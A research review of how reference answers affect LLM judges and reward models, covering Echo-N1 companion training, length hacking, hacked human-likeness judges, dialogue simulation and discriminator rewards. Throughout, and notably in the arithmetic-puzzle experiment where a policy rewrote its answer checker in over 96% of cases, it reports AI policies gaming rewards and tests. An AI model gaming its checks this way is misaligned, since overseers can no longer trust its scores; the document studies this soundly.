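Other judges disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones, wrote candidate answers to match either version, and told the judge to grade by the reference it received. On SciQ, a dataset of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the given reference was 98.5% with true references, 77.1% with plausible false ones, and 49.8% with random answers of the same type. The most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the false reference.

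Judges can follow a false reference or overrule it, probably depending on how sure they are of the answer. Krumdick and colleagues used hard finance problems with subtle mistakes, while SciQ asks about settled science. Overruling a reference could be a problem when the judge is wrong, but GPT-4o followed the human references well on finance questions it had failed, so this may not happen often. Reasoning also helps. On the random replacements, Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, which suggests that current judges have much less trouble with false references.

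In chat, a reference is more likely to be mediocre than false. Shi and colleagues tested references from weaker models on four of their datasets. Llama 3.1 70B, a strong judge, scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from a 7-billion-parameter model (Tulu 2), 85.0% with references from a 12-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. References from a much weaker model therefore didn't hurt the strong judge, but they barely helped it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a weak judge, improved from 71.0% to 73.1% with the Tulu references, nearly matching its 73.5% with GPT-4o's.

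Improving on GPT-4o's references also helped a little. An expert who saw neither the replies nor the human verdicts rewrote 23 references for adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged. GPT-4o's accuracy on the adversarial set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and three other judges improved by about the same amount. The researchers chose these cases because GPT-4o had failed them, so its score was unlikely to fall.

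### Does the gain extend to conversation?

Results differ widely between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. The table below breaks down the results for the 11 judges. The middle column gives the highest score any prompt reached on each dataset without an outside reference.

| Dataset | Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt | Best prompt without an outside reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
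| *HREF* | 75.4% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| InstruSum | 71.0% | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 67.8% | 71.5% | 74.9% |
| LLMBar, ordinary | 83.4% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| MT-Bench | 70.9% | 76.5% | 76.7% |

On MT-Bench, the only conversational set, RefEval beat its reference-free counterpart by 5.8 points but the best reference-free prompt by just 0.2. Picking the best of several prompts after the fact raises the scores in the middle column, but it does so for every dataset, and RefEval still led by 1.3 to 5.4 points on the others. In conversation, much of the gain that seemed to come from the reference could be had by rewording the prompt without one. Having the judges vote using references from several frontier models barely changed their accuracy on MT-Bench, which went from 76.7% to 76.8%.

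The two largest judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, did worse on MT-Bench with RefEval (79.5%) than with LLMBar's basic prompt (82.4%). The difference is about six of the 200 pairs per judge, which could easily be chance. There was also little room for improvement, since the human annotators agreed only 81% of the time. On the adversarial pairs, where annotators agreed 95% of the time, RefEval raised the same two judges' accuracy from 73.5% to 81.3%.

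MT-Bench mixes writing and role-play with mathematics and coding, so it isn't a pure test of conversation, and Shi and colleagues don't break down the judges' accuracy by category. They also left brainstorming and open questions out of the pairs they took from *HREF*, partly because those tasks are more subjective. That makes sense if the aim is clean labels, but it removed some of the tasks most like chat.

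In the original experiments in *HREF*, human-written references made GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo agree more with people on open questions, summarization, and fact checking, but didn't help Llama models. This reverses the pattern in which weak judges gain most from references. Perhaps open-ended tasks require a judge to tell which differences from the reference matter, and weak judges can look up facts in it but can't do this.

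Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, most directly compared the effect of references on factual questions with one right answer and on news summaries. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. On the factual questions, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Some of that gain is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. On the news summaries, giving the judge a human-written reference summary as well as the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%.

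Their explanation is that the judge flags details in a summary as unsupported when the reference leaves them out, even though the article supports them. The remark about careful drivers in the warm reply is the same sort of detail. The experiment used one judge and one dataset for each kind of task, though repeat runs gave nearly the same numbers.

This seems to conflict with InstruSum, where references improved the judging of summaries, but a difference between the tasks probably explains it. The InstruSum judges chose between two summaries, and both would contain material missing from the reference, so a bias against such material would partly cancel. The bias would not cancel when a judge looks for errors in a single text. If this explanation is right, a reference is safer when the judge compares two rollouts than when it marks one for departures from the reference.

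*RAVEL* (2026) found that references also made a judge much more accurate on open-ended work. It had 36 people with backgrounds in writing rate texts by language models, then tested whether the judge ordered pairs of texts as the raters did. Without the reference, agreement on writing a whole piece fell from 92% to 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On filling in missing text, expanding and editing, it fell from 88–90% to 64–72%. The figures are all even numbers, which would fit about 50 pairs per task, but drops this large are unlikely to be noise. So a reference can help even when a task has no single right answer. It may be enough that people broadly agree on what good work looks like, as experts following shared guidelines might. Users may not agree that much about a consoling message.

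### Replies that no policy optimized

All these tests used existing replies from models that weren't being trained against the judge. Accuracy on such replies counts every mistake by the judge equally, but mistakes that give a reply too much reward matter more in training, because the policy learns to repeat those replies.

Suppose one judge gives a wrong verdict on 20% of replies, chosen at random. A second judge is wrong only about replies that end with a certain flattering sentence, which it always accepts, and 1% of the test replies end that way. The second judge is 99% accurate and the first only 80%, but the first may be safer to train against because its mistakes add noise without favoring any particular kind of reply. With the second judge, the flattering sentence always earns full reward, so training will make it increasingly common on prompts where the policy rarely writes a good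 reply.

A reference could reduce a judge's bias toward flattery by showing that a good reply doesn't need it. It could also introduce a new weakness, such as making the judge accept any reply with the reference's opening and layout. An average over ordinary replies might not reveal either effect.

LLMBar's adversarial pairs come closest to testing this, because the worse reply in each pair is attractive by design. Even with a reference, the 11 judges preferred that reply about a quarter of the time. But those replies are fixed too, while a policy gets thousands of attempts, with a score after each one. Shi and colleagues went on to train better models with the reference-guided judge than with the reference-free one. But when Zhang and colleagues trained their companion chatbot, the policy hacked the more accurate scorer sooner.

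## Training an empathetic companion to beat a reference reply

Researchers can directly test whether a reference protects a policy by training twice against the same scorer, once with a reference and once without. Zhang and colleagues at NatureSelect, a start-up that develops AI companions, did this in late 2025, using conversations much like the one about the driving test. They built their model, Echo-N1, from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on example conversations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to answer upset users better than a reference reply does.

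### References with known flaws

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references. For each conversation, it described the user's personality, preferences and sore points, then wrote five replies and scored them from 1 to 5. The annotator who had labeled the conversation checked the results, since other raters might judge by their own taste instead of the user's.

The scale is strict. A reply with the right intention but definite mistakes in wording, timing or depth gets a 3, and a 5 is described in the instructions as "almost impossible to achieve". For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues used replies that had scored 3 as references, so the policy only had to beat an acceptable reply with known flaws.

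Before training, they also sampled several replies to each prompt from the policy and discarded the prompts where the policy nearly always beat the reference, because it would have learned little from them.

### The two judges

The empathy judge, which decides whether a rollout beats the reference, is also a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. Given the conversation and both replies, it describes the user and what they need at that moment, then picks the better reply. In one of the paper's examples, a student preparing for an exam is breaking down over how much there is to memorize. One reply sympathizes and asks whether the student is still memorizing. The other calls the memorizing torture and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge picks the second, on the grounds that the question in the first steers the student back to the painful task.

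The judge learned from pairs that each contained a polished reply by Gemini and a lower-scoring one. When it was rewarded only for picking the right reply, the reward soon reached its maximum and accuracy on held-out pairs then fell, which shows that a judge can overfit even when every training pair has a known answer. Multiplying that reward by a score for the quality of the judge's reasoning kept accuracy rising.

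A second judge reads the conversation so far and the reply, without a reference. It gives 1 point if it classifies the reply as written by a person and 0 if by a machine. The formula for the total reward adds the two judges' points, but the paper's description of the data assigns the empathy judge to emotional conversations and the human-likeness judge to small talk, so it is unclear whether one reply could earn points from both.

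### Length hacking with and without a reference

For comparison with the empathy judge, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs. When they used it as the reward, training failed quickly under both GRPO and its variant DAPO. Replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps, regardless of their content.

They then compared three ways of turning WorldPM's output into a reward. The first used the raw score without a reference. The second used WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the rollout was better than a fixed reference, and the third reduced that estimate to 1 or 0.

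| Grader | Reference | Reward | Start of length hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM | None | Raw score | About 3,000 samples |
| WorldPM | Yes | Probability of beating the reference | About 4,000 samples |
| WorldPM | Yes | 1 or 0 | Later still |
| Empathy judge, with the human-likeness judge | Yes | 1 or 0 | None seen |

With a reference, training ran for about a third longer before the replies became bloated, and the reward rose more smoothly. But the policy eventually learned the same reward hack. The paper gives no figure for the delay with binary rewards.

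In the WorldPM runs, reward and reply length rose together with the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. When entropy peaked and began to fall, the reward was already close to its maximum. This pattern fits a policy that tries many kinds of reply, finds long ones that score well and then settles on them. With the empathy judge, entropy rose and fell similarly, but the reward grew steadily and never jumped.

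### Why an accurate scorer failed

WorldPM had looked like the better grader before training. On held-out pairs from the annotators whose conversations supplied the training data, it picked the better reply 98.0% of the time, and the empathy judge did so 93.3% of the time. On pairs with replies from a different model, Kimi K2, WorldPM scored 78.3% and the empathy judge 69.0%.

The empathy judge faced a stricter test, though, because a pair counted as correct only if it chose the better reply in both orders. A scalar model scores each reply separately, so order doesn't matter. If the empathy judge got one order right in every pair it failed, its ordinary accuracy would be 96.7% on the first set and 84.5% on the second. WorldPM's lead on the first set may therefore be very small, and the empathy judge may even have been more accurate on the second. That makes the choice between them less surprising,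 but it doesn't explain how a scorer with 98% accuracy could fail within a few steps.

The training pairs are the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues used only high-scoring replies as the better reply in each pair, and these were usually longer than the rejected ones. They checked by hand and found that longer replies often were better, but WorldPM apparently learned to rely on length. Held-out pairs from the same source share that pattern, so relying on length works on them too. In an extreme case where the better reply is longer in 98 of 100 pairs, a scorer that only counts words is 98% accurate. A policy can then produce long, empty replies that hardly appear in the test set.

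*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) argues that a reward model has to be reliable on the responses that optimization steers the policy toward.

One response is to put hacked replies in the test set. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models on pairs of replies, one good and one hacked. On average, the models scored the good reply higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but one model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 21.4% of pairs in the "hedge stripping" category. Larger models weren't always more reliable, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. WorldPM, which is larger than any of the eight, is consistent with that.

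### When hacked replies made a poor test

The human-likeness judges are a second case in which accuracy misled the developers, and here even a test made of hacked replies suggested the wrong conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues first tried prompting existing models to tell human writing from machine writing. The reward kept rising while the policy's replies became stranger. One reply rambled about secular morality and ended by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human-written with 95% confidence, attributing the broken sentences to overwhelming emotion.

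Zhang and colleagues collected replies like this as a second test set and trained two judges, one that reads only the reply and one that also reads the conversation before it.

| Judge | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Accuracy on replies from hacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
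| Trained judge, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Zhang and colleagues considered only the judge that reads the conversation usable, although the judge that reads only the reply looked better on these figures. Training with the reply-only judge led to severe reward hacking. The policy wrote messages that sounded natural but made no sense as answers to the user, and the judge could not detect this without seeing the conversation.

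The hacked replies in the test had exploited earlier judges. A new judge has different weaknesses, and training against it will push the policy toward those. The test set may also be too small to cover many kinds of hack, since the percentages are consistent with a set of 96 replies. It is still odd that the judge that saw the conversation misjudged two thirds of the hacked replies but caused no trouble in training. Perhaps the policy rarely produced such replies in those runs, or the empathy judge gave them no reward when it did.

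The human-likeness reward worked only because the judge could check each reply against the conversation. A reference answer similarly gives the judge something outside the reply to check it against, but the judge didn't need one here.

### How much the reference contributed

The comparison between 3,000 and 4,000 samples is the only direct test of a reference in these experiments, but the two runs also used different kinds of score. The run without a reference used WorldPM's raw score, which has no upper limit, while the other used a probability, which can't exceed 1. Compressing a score into a fixed range can slow hacking by itself, so some of the delay may not come from the reference.

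A third run could have separated the two effects by squashing WorldPM's score around a fixed threshold, with no reference. Earlier reward-shaping experiments leave its likely result unclear. Fu and colleagues got most of the benefit by bounding rewards without a reference, which suggests that squashing explains most of the delay. But Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that a fixed threshold did worse than the raw score, which suggests that the reference matters.

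The difference could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much the start of hacking varies between runs. But the difference is in the expected direction, and the further delay with binary rewards fits the same pattern.

For the WorldPM comparison, Zhang and colleagues also used different references, taking the high-scoring replies from their preference pairs instead of the replies scored 3 that they used in the main training. (Elsewhere the paper calls its references "high-quality" without distinguishing the two.) WorldPM favors length and the high-scoring replies were long, so short, sensible rollouts may seldom have beaten them, and most of the reward would then have gone to long rollouts. References that had scored 3 might have delayed the hacking for longer.

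The stable run with the empathy judge is more impressive, but it provides even less evidence about the effect of references. Compared with the WorldPM runs, it used a different type of grader, had that grader read both replies together, and added the human-likeness judge. The human-likeness judge could have kept replies short without a reference, because people rarely write long messages in a chat. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train with the empathy judge but without a prepared reference. They could have done so by having it compare the policy's rollouts with one another, as Jia and colleagues did for creative writing.

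So the experiments support the modest claim that comparison with a reference, together with squashing, delayed one kind of reward hacking with one flawed scorer. Zhang and colleagues go further, describing reward based on a reference as "more effective for non-verifiable tasks", but their evidence for the whole training method is better than their evidence for this part of it.

### Did the companion get better?

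A reward that rises without a jump doesn't prove that the replies improved. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether they had by giving each model human-written conversations of 15 turns and having it answer one more message. An LLM judge preferred Echo-N1's answer to the original Qwen3-32B's in 79.9% of comparisons. It preferred Echo-N1's answer to that of Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial model, in 95.5% of comparisons, but to Kimi K2's in only 38.0%.

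The contribution of reinforcement learning is clearer when Echo-N1 is compared with the fine-tuned model it started from, which it beat 65.9% of the time. Strangely, the original Qwen3-32B also beat the fine-tuned model, 64.8% of the time, so Echo-N1 did better against the stronger of these two opponents. The judge's preferences evidently don't reduce to a simple, single scale of quality.

The second test placed each model in 30 simulated conversations of up to 45 turns. One language model played a distressed user, and another judged whether each reply met that user's needs. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 conversations according to the paper's text, but in 17 according to its case-by-case listing. The original Qwen3-32B succeeded in none and Doubao in 4. Echo-N1's composite score on the test was 72.6, compared with 14.8 for the original model and 90.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

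In the simulated conversations, Echo-N1 also tended to help users rethink their problems but made little headway on emotional warmth, a surprising weakness in a model trained to be empathetic. The empathy judge's instructions may be partly responsible. According to them, a reply should first acknowledge the user's view of events, and merely soothing the resulting emotions limits its depth. If the judge followed those instructions, the policy would have earned more reward by analyzing than by comforting, even with a reference reply to beat, because the judge's criteria still determine which reply is better.

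General ability changed little on one public test, where the instruction-following score rose from 79.0 to 82.6. On a private test of memory, common sense and keeping track of who said what, the score fell from 45.5% to 34.6%. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have caused that fall, since fine-tuning had already lowered the score to 29.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the fine-tuning data, only 4.45% of which was high-quality companionship conversations. The percentages would fit a test of 55 questions, in which case the model answered only three more questions correctly after reinforcement learning than before it.

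Nearly all this evidence comes from language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references and the replies used to train the empathy judge, and it then judged both the fixed and the simulated conversations. Echo-N1 may therefore have become better at writing replies that Gemini in particular rates highly. A panel of four language models also rated it above the original Qwen3-32B, 75 points to 52, but one of the four was Gemini. The paper reports no comparison in which people talked to both models and said which they preferred.

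### A baseline that changed

Two later papers from the same company raise a more specific doubt about the simulated test, because they report very different scores for Qwen3-32B. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in detail and again gives the model a score of 14.8. Its ranking of 16 models doesn't include Echo-N1. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) appears to use the same test, since the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet match to the decimal. But in *MICA* the untrained Qwen3-32B scores 68.9 and succeeds in 19 of the 30 conversations.

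If 68.9 is the right baseline, Echo-N1 gained less than four points, with a score of 72.6, and succeeded in fewer conversations than the model it started from. The other results in *MICA* suggest that 14.8 is the odd figure. Qwen3-8B scores 13.3 there and Qwen3-14B scores 53.5, so one would expect the 32-billion-parameter model to do better than either. A change in settings, such as whether the model reasons before it answers, might account for the difference. Until someone explains it, the jump from 0 successes to 14 is weak evidence that the training worked. The wins on fixed conversations don't depend on this baseline.

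### Later companions without references

The same company has since moved to a reward that needs no reference. Echo-N1 trained by writing one reply to each fixed conversation history, so Gemini could prepare a reference for each one. In a live conversation, the user responds differently to each rollout, so by the second turn a reference written in advance may answer a message the user never sent.

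*MICA* instead rewards progress during a simulated conversation. A judge keeps three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, for how far the user still is from feeling understood, feeling comforted and feeling able to act. Together they give a distance from the point at which the user needs nothing more:

$$d_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}, \qquad r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

The reward for the reply at turn $t$, $r_t$, is the reduction in that distance. A reply that moves the user from a distance of 30 to 27 earns 3, and one that increases the distance earns a negative reward. The standard of comparison is thus the same user's previous state. Training also credits a reply for progress in later turns, because good support may take time to work.

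This raised Qwen3-32B's score on the simulated test from 68.9 to 84.2, averaged over three runs. GRPO with one reward for the whole conversation reached 73.6. Replacing the training judge with either of two others changed the number of successful conversations by no more than one. But the training used the same kind of simulator as the test. On EQ-Bench, an emotional-intelligence test with a different judge, the score rose only 1.7 points, from 74.0 to 75.7.

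Other groups have also trained empathetic models without references. *RLVER* uses a simulated user's emotion score as its reward, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends both *RLVER* and *MICA* with rubrics that change each turn, and reports improvements according to three LLM judges. None of these experiments tested whether a reference would have helped.

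A grader without a reference can still reward empty sympathy. *EMPA* tested this by replacing 98 replies with hollow ones, such as platitudes, motivational slogans and psychological jargon. A judge that scored replies directly gave the hollow ones higher scores on average than the originals, and lowered the score in only 25.5% of cases. A rubric that required evidence for each criterion lowered the score in 85.9% of cases, though usually only slightly. Measuring whether each reply moved the user in the needed direction lowered 81.6% of scores, with an average penalty about twelve times as large as the rubric's.

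## Training a model to reproduce the human's next turn

A grader can reward hollow replies even when it has a reference. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict a person's next reply in a conversation, with the real reply as the reference. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but the model's replies became so unnatural that human annotators never preferred one to the real reply.

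### Rewarding similarity to the real reply

The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of short everyday dialogues between two speakers. Gandhi and colleagues cut the dialogues after every turn, producing 76,052 training examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the next turn. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters, served as both the policy and the judge.

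The policy wrote 16 rollouts for each example. The judge gave each rollout two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether it had the same meaning and intent as the real reply and one for whether it preserved all the information in that reply. The reward was the sum of the two scores. In one run the policy replied directly, and in another it wrote out its reasoning first.

Gandhi and colleagues kept these two criteria after a small test on 50 examples that people had annotated. They dropped intention and style because Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than the small judge, agreed only weakly with people on them (correlations of 0.34 and 0.35). On the two criteria they kept, Claude's correlation with people was above 0.5, and so was the small judge's correlation with Claude. This agreement is modest, and it seems to have been measured on ordinary replies.

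| Training | Reasoning first | Judge's reward at the end | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Wins against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Similarity reward | No | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Similarity reward | Yes | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability reward | Yes | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

For the last column, two annotators each looked at 100 conversations per model and picked the more natural and appropriate of two continuations, or called a tie, without knowing which one a person had written. A model whose replies were as good as the human ones would score about 50%.

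The log-probability measures how well a model predicts real replies it hasn't trained on. If the figures are averages per token, as seems likely, the untrained model typically gave each token of the real reply a probability of about 3%, and the policy that reasoned before replying to the judge gave each token about 0.004% by the end of training.

### What the policy wrote

Without reasoning, the policy learned to write implausibly long monologues full of tangential worries and repeated statements. With reasoning, it repeatedly affirmed what the other speaker had said and was excessively polite. Other hacks included needless clarifying questions, word-for-word copies of recent turns, and several alternative lines in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler hacks with filters and added a reward based on length, but the policy found others.

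The reward probably encouraged some of this. The completeness score depends on whether the rollout contains everything in the real reply, so extra material doesn't lower it. The conversation also doesn't determine which reply the person gave. After "I failed my driving test again", a friend might sympathize, ask what happened or suggest going for a drink. A rollout that does all three covers the reference whichever it was, so even a perfect judge should give it a high completeness score. Listing alternatives in parentheses is a cruder way of doing the same thing.

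The similarity score should have penalized such replies, and with a better judge it might have. The same hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

The fall in log-probability is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained another small Qwen model on mathematics problems with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The share of problems it solved rose from 14% to 38%, while its average log-probability for the correct answers fell from −2.57 to −3.55. This can happen because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy's probability on its likeliest outputs, and confident mistakes lower the average log-probability sharply. The human comparisons are more convincing, since a drop from 36.5% to zero in about 200 judgments is too large to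 be chance.

### The log-probability alternative

Gandhi and colleagues tested an alternative that needs no judge and trains the policy to make the real reply more probable. When the policy replies directly, this is supervised fine-tuning. The mathematics is harder when the policy reasons first, because the dataset contains conversations and replies but not the thoughts behind them, which makes those thoughts a latent (unobserved) variable.

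Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $z$ the reasoning and $y^*$ the real reply. The policy might write many different lines of reasoning, so its overall probability of giving the real reply is an average over all of them:

$$p(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\,p(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

Training should raise the logarithm of this average, but optimizing it directly is unstable. Jensen's inequality offers a substitute. The logarithm's curve bends downward, so the logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

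$$\log p(y^* \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y^* \mid x, z)\big] = \mathcal{L}$$

Suppose the policy is equally likely to produce either of two lines of reasoning, and the real reply has probability 0.2 after one and 0.02 after the other. The average probability is 0.11, and its logarithm is −2.21. The average of the two logarithms is −2.76. Training raises the average of the logarithms, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability.

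The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, the direction in which training adjusts the policy's parameters, has two parts:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,\nabla \log p(y^* \mid x, z) \;+\; \big(\log p(y^* \mid x, z) - b\big)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x)\,\big]$$

The first part is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the real reply more probable after the reasoning the policy has just written. The second is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, with the log-probability of the real reply as the reward. The baseline $b$ comes from the group of 16 samples, as in GRPO.

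Padding can't raise this reward, because it scores the person's reply, not the policy's. The policy reasons without access to that reply, so its reasoning can raise the reward only by improving the prediction. The logarithm also rewards calibrated probabilities. If half of all friends would sympathize and half would ask what happened, the policy does best by giving each kind of reply half the probability. A similarity reward instead favors the single reply that scores best on average, which may be one that both sympathizes and asks what happened.

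The policy trained this way nearly matched the real replies, at 49.75%. But it beat supervised fine-tuning by only 2.5 percentage points, about five judgments out of 200, which could easily be chance. The gap in log-probability, −1.24 against −1.72, is better evidence that the reasoning helped. However, log-probability in that run started at about −2.4, well above the −3.56 reported for the untrained model, so a different prompt format may account for part of the gap.

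Stronger KL penalties made training collapse, so Gandhi and colleagues removed the penalty. They also clipped extreme rewards.

### Longer references

Earlier methods of this kind were designed for short factual answers. VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, rewards reasoning with the probability of the reference answer instead of its logarithm. When only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the average reward from the usual check for a match. For example, if the reference answer is "408" and the policy would write it 30% of the time after some reasoning, the check would give an average reward of 0.3. VeriFree gives exactly 0.3 every time, so it optimizes the same objective with less noise in the reward.

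VeriFree also multiplies the supervised part of the gradient by that probability. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning arrives at 7 apples when the answer is 6. The log-probability method still trains the policy at full strength to write 6 after this faulty reasoning, whereas VeriFree barely does. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with VeriFree scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked answers against the reference during training.

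They kept only training examples with answers shorter than seven tokens. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. A 30-token consoling message whose tokens each have a probability of 30% has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, but the average only moves from 0.54 to 0.55. One unexpected synonym therefore can't dominate the reward. Switching back to a reward based on the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

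RLPR also subtracts the average probability that the policy assigns to the reference's tokens without reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The subtraction alone would cancel under GRPO, so any benefit must come from the clipping, which gives a reward of zero to all reasoning that does worse than no reasoning.

Neither method had been tested on conversation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues came closer by comparing these rewards on two datasets with long answers, one of mathematical proofs and the other (Alpaca) of general instructions. On the proofs, VeriFree had almost no effect. With a Qwen model, the average log-probability of the reference was −1.184 before training and −1.186 after. The log-probability reward raised it to −1.017, the same as supervised fine-tuning. RLPR's average did slightly worse than either.

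Training with the log-probability reward had in effect become supervised fine-tuning. The policy's reasoning shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, little more than formatting. On Alpaca it shrank from 84 tokens to 17, again with no gain over supervised fine-tuning. Penalizing short reasoning or using a stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning long but made the predictions worse.

This conflicts with the result on DailyDialog, where reasoning seemed to help. The difference may be due to the length of the replies. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model can do some of its thinking internally while it writes a long answer, so it needs less reasoning beforehand. A line of everyday dialogue is too short for much of that. They also note that in an earlier study, a related method did beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers when the model was trained for about ten times as long.

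The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise describes log-probabilities as more practical than exact probabilities for long references. It also covers NOVER, a method that ranks the reasoning within each group by how well it predicts the reference, so only the order matters.

### Similarity rewards that didn't collapse

Two later studies rewarded similarity to a real person's reply without the same collapse. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to respond as particular people would to news, blog posts, emails and chatbots. GPT-5-mini judged similarity during training, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged it afterward. Rewarding similarity alone barely raised the average score, from 9.5% to 10.3%. The score reached 13.2% when the model also had to describe the person's stance, emotions and goals and was rewarded separately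 for getting them right.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to play the human user in chats with AI assistants and to write a given person's next comment on Reddit. People picked the model's reply over the real one 49% of the time in chat and 41% on Reddit after supervised fine-tuning. Further training with a similarity reward raised these figures to 50% and 52%.

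So a similarity reward doesn't always produce monologues. The judge in this study had 397 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Gandhi and colleagues' judge, and was instructed to mark down unsupported additions. The policy also lost reward for replies much longer or shorter than the real one. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most. The length penalty also uses the reference, since the real reply sets the target length. It is unlikely to be enough alone, because a length reward in the DailyDialog experiment only led to other hacks.

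The log-probability reward did worse than the similarity reward here, according to an LLM judge. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested only half of the method, because they left out the supervised part of the gradient after finding that training was more stable without it. Their policy had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which may have partly compensated for the omission.

The failure in the DailyDialog experiment shows that giving a weak judge a reference isn't sufficient to prevent reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the reference did harm. Every trained model in the experiment used the real replies, including the one that did best. There was no run in which the judge graded replies without a reference, and such a run might have gone just as badly or worse. The KL penalty was also weak (the paper gives its coefficient as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another), and a stronger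 one might have slowed the hacking.

Even with a stronger judge, researchers still need to check the replies themselves. *OdysSim* (2026), a larger project to simulate human behavior, warns that higher judge scores can come from manipulating the judge or from replies that become too short.

### Matching people in general

A policy can also learn from human writing without having to match any one reply. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a judge, called a discriminator, alongside the policy to tell human writing from the policy's. The policy's reward is

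$$r = c \cdot D$$

where $c$ is 1 if the output passes a separate check and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. An output that fails the check earns nothing, however human it looks.

Their story-writing experiment is the most relevant to chat, because its check was a comparison reward. A judge compared the policy's story with a human story written for the same prompt, and $c$ was 1 if it preferred the policy's. With the discriminator, the policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge not used in training. The model trained with the comparison reward alone had a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% of that model's stories were also overwritten, while almost none of the other models' stories were.

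Beating a human reference evidently didn't keep the policy close to human writing. The policy learned a style that the judge scored highly and used it repeatedly. Counting wins would not reveal this, because each ominous story might be good by itself.

When given whole stories, the discriminator also relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short as each model adapted to the other. Damani and colleagues fixed this by giving the discriminator a summary of each story's plot, style and tone.

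One experiment tested reward hacking with arithmetic puzzles in which the policy could cheat by rewriting the program that checked its answer. With the check alone, the policy cheated in over 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, it cheated in about 1%, although a tenth of the example solutions contained cheating. Cheating rose briefly early in training, then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognize it as typical of the policy. A fixed judge can't adapt this way. But cheating on these puzzles is easy to spot, and none of the experiments involved conversation, where an over-polite reply might be harder to tell from a kind one.

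### Resembling a reply and beating one

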